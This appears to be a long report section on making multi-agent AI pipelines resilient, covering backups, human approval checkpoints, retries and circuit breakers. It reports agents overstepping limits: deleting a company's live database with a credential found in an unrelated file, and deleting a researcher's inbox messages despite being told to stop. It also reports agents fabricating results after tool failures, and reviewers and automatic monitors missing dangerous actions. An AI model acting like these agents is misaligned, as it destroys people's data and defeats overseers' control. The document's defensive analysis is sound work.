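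A safer design lets an ordinary program assign the key. In the invoice pipeline, the orchestrator could give each scan a number when it arrives and attach that number to the payment, however the fourth agent words its request. This would stop a second payment for the same scan, but not a payment to the wrong account. If an employee scanned the invoice twice, each scan would get its own number, and the invoice could still be paid twice.

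Another option is to derive the key from the content of the request, so that two identical requests count as one. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that this could have blocked every harmful change in 14 to 18 of their 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 cases, the key would also have matched changes that the task required, such as putting a product back in a shopping cart after emptying it.

### The PocketOS database

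Whether a company can recover deleted data can depend on where it keeps its backups. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

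The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database. When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's explanation of its action may not describe what caused it, but Crane says nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

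Published accounts differ on how the agent got permission to do this. Crane wrote that the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete storage. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, the agent also found the token on the user's machine.

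Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have created a safer token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations, environments or resources. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but this token gave access to the whole account, and Railway's design had not made the choice obvious. Both agree that the token had far more power than its purpose required.

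A person who made the same deletion on Railway's website could easily have undone it, because volumes deleted there remained recoverable for 48 hours. The agent used Railway's programming interface, which deleted volumes at once. In Perrow's terms, deletion was loosely coupled on the website but tightly coupled through the programming interface. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

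One command deleted both the data and its ordinary backups, which is a common-mode failure. Crane quotes a warning from Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Railway also kept separate "disaster backups" at another site in case it lost a data centre, and it used these to recover the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of the recovery on 27 April.

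For more than 30 hours, however, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their reservations. PocketOS temporarily restored a three-month-old copy and rebuilt bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. This rollback left customers who had joined in the past three months without accounts in the database, while the payment company Stripe was still billing them. The separate backup saved the data, but it provided no slack during the weekend because nobody at PocketOS could use it.

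### The television season

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the second season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige* a month before its planned premiere. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* had reported, citing unnamed sources, that the production company gave an AI agent access to the server that held the finished edit, and that the agent deleted the whole project, several hundred days of work. TV4 confirmed only a "technical breakdown" at that point and said it knew nothing of any AI involvement (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

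TV4 then investigated and denied that AI was responsible. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, told *Aftonbladet* the problem was a failed backup. The investigation attributed the deletion to human error. The incident is poor evidence about agents. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but it is the only party to have given an account under its own name, and the sources' version doesn't explain what the agent was supposed to be doing on the server.

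The incident is better evidence about backups, since the edit was lost regardless of who deleted it. The published accounts don't establish whether the backup was on the same server or had stopped working. The raw footage survived, so the production company could edit the season again, but the delay moved the premiere to 2027.

The company can also recover without a snapshot if the invoice pipeline keeps every original scan where the agents can't change it. It can then rebuild its supplier records from the scans, even after losing the database and its backups. Rebuilding takes longer than restoring a copy, but it also lets the company reread the smudged digit.

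### Does an easy undo encourage risk?

An undo could lead to the overcompensation that Sagan described. A company that can cancel payments for two days might stop checking them beforehand. It could still be better off, because if the undo recovers 80% of wrong payments, the company would have to make more than five times as many of them to lose more money than it did without the undo. It has no such margin with an action that it wrongly believes it can reverse.

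That kind of mistake is easy to make. After the PocketOS recovery, a Railway customer who had accidentally deleted data inside a database asked for the same rescue in a forum thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. According to the reply, the two cases were very different because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume, and this customer had lost only the contents of an intact one. The thread doesn't show that the earlier rescue had made the customer less careful. The incident made at least one other customer more careful, since a user in sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* wrote about adding a further safeguard to the standard backups after reading Crane's post.

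Li's experiments show false confidence more clearly, though in agents. When the strongest models couldn't check whether an action had gone through, they usually asked a simulated human operator, and duplicated the action in 13% of runs with such faults. When they could check, they relied on the result and duplicated the action in about 30%. The check was worse than no check because it missed delayed requests and gave the agents a reason not to ask for help.

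Recovery tools can also interfere with one another. Many programs automatically repeat a failed request without telling the agent. In Li's experiments, adding this feature reduced the share of runs that performed every action exactly once from 72% to 50%. Repeated attempts also prolonged the AWS outage.

Zheng and colleagues propose a more elaborate remedy for duplicate actions after a rollback. A language model would compare each new request with a log of earlier ones and decide whether the agent was repeating itself or doing something new. They had not yet built it, and they acknowledge that the model could misjudge requests. A wrong judgement could block a payment owed to the supplier, so the company would also need a way to correct the recovery system's mistakes.

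Railway's 48-hour delay adds much less complexity, because no program has to work out what an agent meant. Abdelwahab describes the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". A delay suits deletions because few are urgent. Payments are harder to delay, because paying late can cause its own problems and the supplier may not be willing to wait long enough for most mistakes to be caught.

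## Do human checkpoints stop a spreading fault?

A delay before a payment helps only if someone uses it to look for mistakes. A human checkpoint gives a person that job and makes the pipeline wait for their approval. Maas similarly counted on human institutions to act as a brake on automated decisions. A company can also have someone watch the agents and interrupt them, or call someone in after the agents fail.

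| Arrangement | What the person sees | How long the person has | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | One proposed action, often without its background | As long as the pipeline can wait | The action and everything after it |
| Monitoring with power to interrupt | A running record of what the agent is doing | Until the next irreversible action | Only what the agent has not yet done |
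| Call-in after the agents fail | An alarm, the agents' account of events, and a system they may have altered | Whatever time the accident leaves | The remaining damage |

Approval gives the person the most power but often very little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

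Someone who monitors an agent sees more but has to keep up with it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate their users. Supervision made the manipulation less likely to succeed in 14 of 16 tasks, often because the person ended the task. But eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too fast.

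A human checkpoint also requires that the person be able to stop the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. A language model can ignore an instruction, but an ordinary program can stop the agent by withholding its access.

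### How much one person can review

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person needs 90 seconds to review each one. Reviewing them all takes five hours for every hour the agent runs. If the agent waits for each approval, it slows to 40 actions an hour. If only two of the 200 actions are irreversible, reviewing just those takes three minutes.

Two irreversible actions in 200 is a realistic figure for some agents. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% were irreversible, or 1.6 in 200. A language model judged which calls were irreversible, and about half the calls came from software engineering, where people can undo most changes. The invoice pipeline, by contrast, makes an irreversible payment for every invoice.

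Reviewing takes time from other work too. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that both checks AI output and handles the remaining tasks, so each extra minute of checking delays the rest of the queue. Companies also have commercial reasons to reduce the time people spend on review.

An overloaded reviewer may keep up, however, by looking less carefully. In Yan's experiment, participants who had to allow or refuse every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, about eight seconds each. At that speed, a person could get through 200 actions in 26 minutes. The company would see an empty queue and might conclude that its checkpoint was working.

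In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If a reviewer's load exceeds the maximum, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

### Where to put the checkpoint

Suppose the invoice pipeline handles 100 invoices a day and each review again takes 90 seconds. The table compares three places where the company could put a checkpoint.

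| Position | Review time per day | Chance to stop the misread account number |
|---|---:|---|
| At every step | 12.5 hours | Good when the reviewer sees the scan, or sees the old and new account numbers together |
| Before the payment | 2.5 hours | Good only if the reviewer sees the scan or the old account number |
| After the final report | 2.5 hours | None, because the money has gone |

Checking all five steps takes five times as long as checking once before the payment, but only the checks on the first agent's reading and on the change to the supplier record could stop this fault.

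A checkpoint before the payment can be just as effective if it shows the reviewer evidence from those earlier steps. If it shows only the payment and the current supplier record, the reviewer will see the same wrong account number in both and approve the payment. The company could also use ordinary code to pick out invoices with a changed account number, then have an employee call those suppliers on a phone number it already had. If three invoices a day each needed a ten-minute call, this would take half an hour a day.

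*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested how the placement of checks matters, using automatic checks, which don't get tired. Without a check, 60.7% of planted errors survived to the end of a pipeline. A check after the last agent reduced this only to 58.4%, while checks at every hand-off reduced it to 16.2%. The check at the end could detect errors, but no later agent could correct them, so it would have been more useful if it could have blocked the report. In about a third of the cases the earlier checks caught, the next agent removed the wrong figure but failed to insert the right one.

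The best number of human checkpoints may lie between a single check at the end and a check after every step. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) used a mathematical model to choose when users should confirm an agent's work, weighing the time spent checking against the time lost redoing work after a mistake. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took about 14% less time. However, the model minimises time, and a company that makes payments may accept a slower process to prevent a rare loss.

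*pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), which describes a pipeline for developing economic theory, states the usual principle that human judgement belongs where mistakes are hardest to reverse. Applying this principle requires knowing which actions are hard to reverse. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment. Yan also built a program that uses a language model to sort tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. In a simulation where users had forbidden one kind of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category.

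### What people approve

Most of the large-scale data on approvals come from Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code originally asked permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% by August. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users did reject 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they were willing to refuse when they had something meaningful to judge.

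Many users stop answering approval requests. In the February data, people new to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving actions to monitoring them, although the data do not show whether they caught more mistakes. By June, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. In August, Anthropic began replacing the requests by default with an automatic check, called auto mode, on most individual and team plans.

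To compare this automatic check with human review, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of those that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

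The human reviewers would have added very little as a second safeguard. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% overall. If the reviewers' refusals had been independent of the automatic check's, they would have refused about 16.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Its automatic check had missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions from real sessions in the March tests. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

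People did much better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 participants who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. The requests were in plain language, and more than a third deserved refusal. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single bad command among many harmless ones, which is closer to approving invoices.

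Yan's results also suggest that fewer requests do not necessarily make people more careful. Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18. They approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment did not test this. Participants felt equally in control under all the designs.

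Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make people more careful either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which could otherwise explain it if heavier users both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample was not representative.

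*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, advises designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. It also suggests making clear whether an action can be reversed.

### Mistakes that look like good work

A dangerous command is at least visible in the request, but the misread account number is harder to spot because nothing about it looks wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people catch such faults. They gave 36 programmers an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong in a way the supplied tests did not detect. The programmers knew the tests covered only basic functions.

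They found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time making the repair, so the difference does not prove that slower checking works better.

A visible failure made programmers more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty. A reviewer who has just seen 50 correct invoices would be worse placed to catch an error than the programmers in either case.

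Giving reviewers a better display had mixed results in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). In one task in the first study, an agent operating a web browser logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

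People can contribute more when they look at the results themselves. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a scientist worked with a team of agents. Not counting errors that agents or people corrected in their own work, the scientist caught about as many errors as the lead agent in two experiments and about a third as many in the other. The scientist often caught them by using scientific judgement or inspecting plots of the data.

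Companies also need more review when their reviewers are less reliable. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many cases must go to a person for an agent to meet a reliability target. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points, to 76%. In 311 of the 496 configurations, every case had to go to a person.

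### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* argues, in Dissanayake and colleagues' summary, that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. An employee who no longer processes ordinary invoices gets less practice in noticing strange ones, yet the pipeline passes the strange ones to a person.

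Their experiment provides some indirect support. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If skill at the work itself helps people catch mistakes, losing that skill would make them worse supervisors. But the experiment compared only seven advanced programmers with six beginners, and it did not track whether using agents eroded anyone's skills over time. One person in the preliminary interviews did describe their coding skills as "getting rusty".

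About half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues sometimes worked without an agent because they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. A company could likewise keep its employees in practice by having them process some invoices by hand, including a few difficult ones.

### Should agents be the first to respond?

Bainbridge's problem is most serious when a person steps in only after the agents have failed. Software companies are now debating this arrangement for on-call work, in which an engineer must be ready at any hour to deal with faults in a running service.

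Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should respond first and call an engineer only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already assembled. Most alarms need no action, and companies set alarm thresholds high to avoid waking people for nothing. An agent could investigate every small irregularity, such as a service that has become 3% slower, before it becomes an emergency. Tane is building a product based on this idea. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer at the company describes a similar arrangement, in which an agent responds first to failures in the system for building and testing software. In one case, 44 tests had stopped running, and the agent traced the problem to a setting that someone had switched on that morning.

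Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, answered Tane the same month in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, on Surfing Complexity. Hochstein expects agents to fix many problems, but predicts that they will eventually encounter one they can't fix and make it worse by trying. Engineers will arrive late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since. They may also have to work against changes the agents are still making.

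This is a prediction, but ordinary automation has already caused similar trouble, as the health checks did during the AWS outage. Having a person respond first is also risky, because a fault can spread while that person wakes up and gets to a laptop.

Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognise that a problem is beyond it. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some awareness of its limits. But in the 95 failed runs described earlier, agents usually carried on despite evidence that something was wrong. A simple counter does not depend on the agent's judgement. In Claude Code's auto mode, the software returns to human approval after the automatic check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A similar limit on repair attempts would bring in an engineer earlier, though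 even one bad repair can do a lot of damage.

The agent's permissions matter just as much. Tane suggests starting with an agent that can only read the records of a running service and post its diagnosis, then comparing its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. Such an agent cannot directly make the incident worse, although a wrong diagnosis could still mislead the engineers. Hochstein's scenario becomes possible when the agent can carry out repairs without asking.

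### Automation as a partner

David Woods, who studies how people and machines cope with disturbances, treats the problem as one of coordination. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) centers on joint activity, meaning that people and machines must keep adjusting to one another as the situation changes. A capable agent can still work badly with people if they can't tell what it is doing or take over from it smoothly.

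Woods draws on a study by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Automatic systems sometimes counteracted the crew's attempts to recover, or hid the misbehaviour of other automatic systems. Some compensated for a fault until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was even harder to recover from. The crew could then have to take control late and abruptly, as events were speeding up. This closely resembles what Hochstein fears. Because the study covered only incidents and accidents, it can't show how often automation prevented trouble.

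Woods argues that a workable partner shows people what it will do next as well as what it has done, adapts before it runs out of room to act, and lets people change its authority quickly enough to keep pace with events. An agent repairing a telephone network, for example, could show its next planned change and hand over control to engineers while they still had working routes to use. Woods recommends testing people and agents together by disrupting their work and observing how well they coordinate and resume. Reid and colleagues add that reviewers need the authority to pause the workflow, revoke an agent's access to tools and return to manual operation.

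### When a checkpoint is real slack

Slack, in Perrow's sense, lets a system absorb a disturbance, which a delay alone does not do. A human checkpoint provides slack if the person has time to examine the action, evidence that could reveal the fault, and the skill and authority to stop the action before the damage is done. An employee who has ten minutes to phone a supplier about a changed account number may stop a wrong payment. Giving the employee eight seconds to compare two copies of the wrong number would only delay the payment, because the copies match.

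A company can test whether a checkpoint stops faults or only delays them by planting errors, as Reid and colleagues recommend. It could add 20 invoices with wrong account numbers to the approval queue each month, with a separate block to prevent payment. If the reviewer approves 16 of them, the checkpoint mostly just delays that kind of fault, however careful the reviewer believes they are. Planted errors would also make real ones less surprising to the reviewer, but alertness fell quickly in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that a few planted errors each month would not keep anyone watchful.

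This test covers only faults that somebody has thought of, so a good score on wrong account numbers is weak evidence of how the reviewer would handle the unforeseen interactions behind Perrow's system accidents. Exercises of the kind Woods recommends test this better, because participants do not know in advance what will go wrong.

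## What does slack do, and why do deployed pipelines lose it?

Slack in a pipeline can be ten minutes for a reviewer to phone a supplier, money for a second attempt, another tool to fall back on, or limits that keep one agent's mistake from spreading. All of these cost money even when nothing goes wrong, so companies are tempted to cut them.

### Four kinds of slack

| Kind | Example in the invoice pipeline | Fault it can absorb |
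|---|---|---|
| Time | Payments wait in a queue until the afternoon | The bank's payment service is down for an hour |
| Capacity | The budget allows three attempts at each step and a second reading of any smudged scan | A call to the language model fails |
| Substitutes | A second company's model can read the scans, and an employee can pay by hand | The usual model provider has an outage |
| Separation | The fourth agent can send at most $5,000 to an account that nobody has confirmed | Every agent accepts a wrong account number |

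Perrow counted separate subsystems as a sign of linear interactions, not of loose coupling. Separating the parts of a pipeline therefore makes it simpler as well as giving it slack, whereas a queue or a backup model gives it slack but also adds a part.

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) reports a test of a pipeline much like the invoice example. Agents worked out the sales tax on 40 invented cross-border transactions in five steps, which included classifying the goods and finding the right country's rate. Santos ran each case five times in five arrangements, from a single agent to a separate agent for each step. A program checked the format and consistency of the records and allowed a limited number of retries.

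The retries absorbed faults that stopped the work. When an agent timed out or a shared tool failed, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. In one arrangement it rose from 72% to 88%, apparently because the restart made the agent redo the whole case until a version passed the checks. That took about 2.9 times as many tokens.

The same retries did little when the fault looked like valid output. When Santos replaced one record with a wrong one in the correct format, accuracy fell by 19.5 to 48.5 points, and the arrangements that had been most accurate lost the most. At least 88% of these runs still passed every check. This was a small pilot with one inexpensive model, but the misread account number would get through in the same way, because nothing in the pipeline reports a problem that would trigger a retry.

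Spare capacity can help a pipeline recover from visible faults. In a simulation from *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026), plain retrying completed 85.3% of tasks with one recovery attempt and 99.2% with five. Most of the simulation used fixed programs in place of language models, so each retry started afresh. A real agent usually keeps the failed attempt in its record, where it can influence the next one. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) argues for clearing that record before trying again.

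A retried payment also needs the right idempotency key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models would reuse the valid key after a timeout when they were also offered another one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the other key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other models chose correctly every time.

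Substitutes have a similar weakness, because an agent may invent one. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that between 6% and 26% of runs with a failed tool ended in a confident fabrication. The figure reached 38% when the tool returned part of the data, but agents usually admitted failure when the tool returned a flat refusal. If the supplier database is down and the pipeline falls back on an old copy without bank details, that copy could be more dangerous than no copy, since an agent might invent the missing details.

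Separation is the only one of the four that limits the damage when nobody notices the fault. With the $5,000 limit, the misread digit can cost the company at most $5,000 instead of $50,000. The limit has to be in ordinary software, so that nothing the agent says can override it. Brooker (2026), in *It's time to be right*, describes AWS products that apply fixed rules to an agent's tool calls in this way. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents, includes a "bulkhead", named after the walls that divide a ship's hull, which caps the number of simultaneous calls to any one resource. A slow search service then can't tie up the whole pipeline. Both sources describe designs but don't test how much harm those designs prevent.

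### When recovery causes the overload

Retries use capacity that other work may need. A timeout is the longest a program waits for an answer before giving up. A rate limit is the most requests a provider accepts in a given period, such as 15 a minute. Backoff means waiting longer after each failed attempt, and jitter adds a random amount to the wait so that clients don't all retry at the same time.

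*Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an Amazon Builders' Library guide to ordinary networked software, calls retries "selfish" because the client takes more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. If five layers of software each try three times, one customer request can become 3⁵ = 243 requests to the database at the bottom.

That is the worst case, in which every attempt fails. If each attempt fails with probability p and a program allows n retries, the expected number of attempts is

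1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ

If each attempt fails with probability 0.5 and a service retries up to three times, it makes an average of 1.875 attempts per request. Three such layers can multiply the load by up to 1.875³, or about 6.6. Mehan and Saluja (2026) derived the formula for this growth in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, then simulated a chain of five ordinary services. The load grew by only 34% in the worst scenario, mostly because full queues rejected requests. Standard retries still cut the success rate from 55.4% to 41.5%, because they took places in the queue from new requests.

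In a retry storm, repeated requests keep a service overloaded after the original cause has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. When interference from another program cuts its capacity to 600, requests time out, clients send them again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000 but the load stays at 1,400, so the service never catches up. Overloads that outlasted their cause accounted for 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade. This evidence also comes from ordinary software, not agent pipelines.

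Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, produced a retry storm on a server running a language model. Requests arrived at 60% of the server's capacity, apart from a 107-second burst at 2.7 times capacity. Each simulated client gave up after two minutes and retried up to three times. Without retries, the server recovered within about nine minutes of the burst. With retries, every request became four, which raised the load from 60% to 240% of capacity. None of the requests that arrived in the twelve minutes after the burst got an answer in time, on any of the three models tested.

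Having the server drop requests whose clients had given up raised the share answered to between 12% and 38%, but service did not recover. A typical retry reached the front of the queue with less than half a second left before its own client gave up.

Two other remedies did restore service. The first was a retry budget, which allowed one retry for every ten new requests. It worked by refusing any further retries, and about half of the requests from the burst never got an answer. The second attached each retry to the work already under way for the same request. Every request then got an answer, though many from the burst were late.

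Attaching retries to earlier requests conflicted with dropping abandoned ones. If the server dropped a request immediately, the retry had nothing to attach to, and the overload continued. Waiting ten seconds before dropping it provided enough slack to solve the problem. The conflict was a small example of the interactions Perrow warned about, in this case between two sensible protections.

This experiment used scripted clients rather than agents, and service recovered from a smaller burst, at 1.5 times capacity, despite the retries. But an agent pipeline could create the larger kind of burst by itself. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes agents that all switch to the same backup provider during an outage, and simulates 100 of them sharing a limit of 15 requests a minute. Taking turns, they would need almost seven minutes to make one request each. If they all retry every second, they keep hitting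 the limit, so a shared backup can fail when the agents need it.

### Circuit breakers and coordination

A circuit breaker is a program that stops calls to a failing service. It counts recent errors, and if they pass a threshold, such as half of the last 20 calls, it blocks all calls for a set time. It then lets one test call through and resumes normal traffic if that call succeeds. In the invoice pipeline, a breaker could pause payments while the bank's service was down. It would not stop payments to the wrong account number, because the bank would report each one as a success.

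The better evidence on breakers comes from simulations of ordinary software. When two of Mehan and Saluja's five services gradually slowed down, 63.7% of requests succeeded with a breaker, compared with 55.1% with standard retries and 65.4% with no retries. The breaker undid most of the harm caused by retries but did no better than never retrying.

Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, simulated a circuit breaker that blocks only retries and found that it works less well when traffic comes from many small clients. Each client makes too few calls to estimate the failure rate, so its breaker often trips too early. A token bucket, which gives a client more retries as its calls succeed, allows too many retries in this case. Agents that run for one task and then shut down are also small clients, so a breaker inside each agent would probably trip too early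 as well.

Sharing information between clients would help, but it would add another component. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HiveMind*, built such a component after running 11 coding agents at once on a single account. Three of the agents failed with connection errors, each after using about 45,000 tokens. The researchers believe all 11 would have finished if the agents had started five seconds apart.

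HiveMind sits between the agents and the provider, limits how many requests are in progress, and spaces out retries. In tests with a simulated provider and ten or more simple programs standing in for agents, 72% to 100% of the programs failed without HiveMind and 0% to 18% failed with it. Seven of 11 failed when retries were switched off. Only one failed when the part containing the circuit breaker was switched off, but two of 11 had failed in another run of the same scenario with the complete system. The tests give good evidence for coordinated retries and almost none for the breaker.

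Some agents have no limit on retries, tool calls or turns. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects for loops that might never end and reported 74 possible cases, 47 of which had no such limit. That is a small share of the projects, but such a scan can both miss cases and raise false alarms.

### What faster pipelines give up

Agents spend much of their time waiting. *SPORK* (2026) found that waiting for tools took 16% to 37% of total running time on three sets of tasks. Most ways of making a pipeline faster or cheaper shorten a wait, reuse earlier work or remove a check, and any of these changes can remove a chance to catch a fault.

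**Parallel subagents.** An orchestrator can give parts of a task to several agents at once. Santos notes that Anthropic reported that such a team did 90.2% better than a single agent on an internal research test, using about 15 times as many tokens. The time saved depends on how much of the work is independent. *SPORK* found that only 15% to 25% of tool calls could run alongside the previous call. On the web-search tasks, where tools took 19% of the time, overlapping those calls would save at most about 5% if all calls took equally long. Separate agents can also overlap their reasoning, so they may save more. But the pipeline loses the order of its steps. If the agents that match the invoice and prepare the payment start together, a failed match can no longer prevent the payment from being prepared, so a later step has to stop the payment.

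A program can guess an agent's next tool call and start it before the agent asks. In *TomasuLLM*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) made coding agents 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast this way. The early calls run in sandboxes, and the program accepts their results only after confirming every earlier step. The method therefore keeps the check on earlier steps, and its main drawback is the computing time wasted on wrong guesses.

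Other designs give up more slack. In *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026), the model predicts what a tool will return and continues working from that prediction. It keeps the work if the real result is the same or close enough, so it might well accept an account number that is wrong by one digit. *ETA* (2026) cuts the model's reasoning short when the result of an early call arrives. Reasoning after that point took 38.9% of the time in turns where the program accepted the early call, so stopping it could save a lot of time, but an agent might have used some of that time to revise its decision.

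A shared cache stores earlier work for reuse. In Zhang and Wang's experiment, all requests began with the same 2,000 tokens out of about 12,000, and the server processed that part only once, which cut the reading by roughly a sixth. This removes very little slack, because the text is identical each time. A cache of answers is riskier. If the fourth agent uses a copy of the supplier record made in the morning, it will miss a correction that an employee made at noon, and so will every other agent that reads the copy.

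Moving a check from Anthropic's Opus model to its smaller Haiku model would cut the check's price by about 95%, based on the prices Agyemang and colleagues give ($15 and $0.80 per million input tokens). But if the smaller model catches 70% of wrong account numbers instead of 90%, three times as many get through.

Cutting review time from 90 seconds to eight for each of 100 invoices a day saves more than two hours, but leaves the reviewer no time to open the scan. Approving the invoices automatically saves only another 13 minutes, and may lose little protection, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's hurried testers refused.

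These savings can also undermine one another. Starting calls early is safe as long as a careful check comes before anything takes effect. If a company later moves this check to a smaller model, the early calls become less safe too, even though nobody has changed that part of the pipeline.

### Why the loss goes unnoticed

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a general explanation in 1997. He pictured an organisation as working inside three boundaries: bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff try to avoid overwork by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the work towards the accident boundary, which nobody can see clearly until they cross it.

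Better technology does not necessarily relieve the pressure. David Woods, drawing on Larry Hirschhorn, describes a "law of stretched systems": people soon use any new capacity to do more work or do it faster. Suppose the invoice pipeline's error rate halves and the company responds by processing four times as many invoices with the same reviewer. It will make twice as many wrong payments as before, and the reviewer will have a quarter of the time for each invoice.

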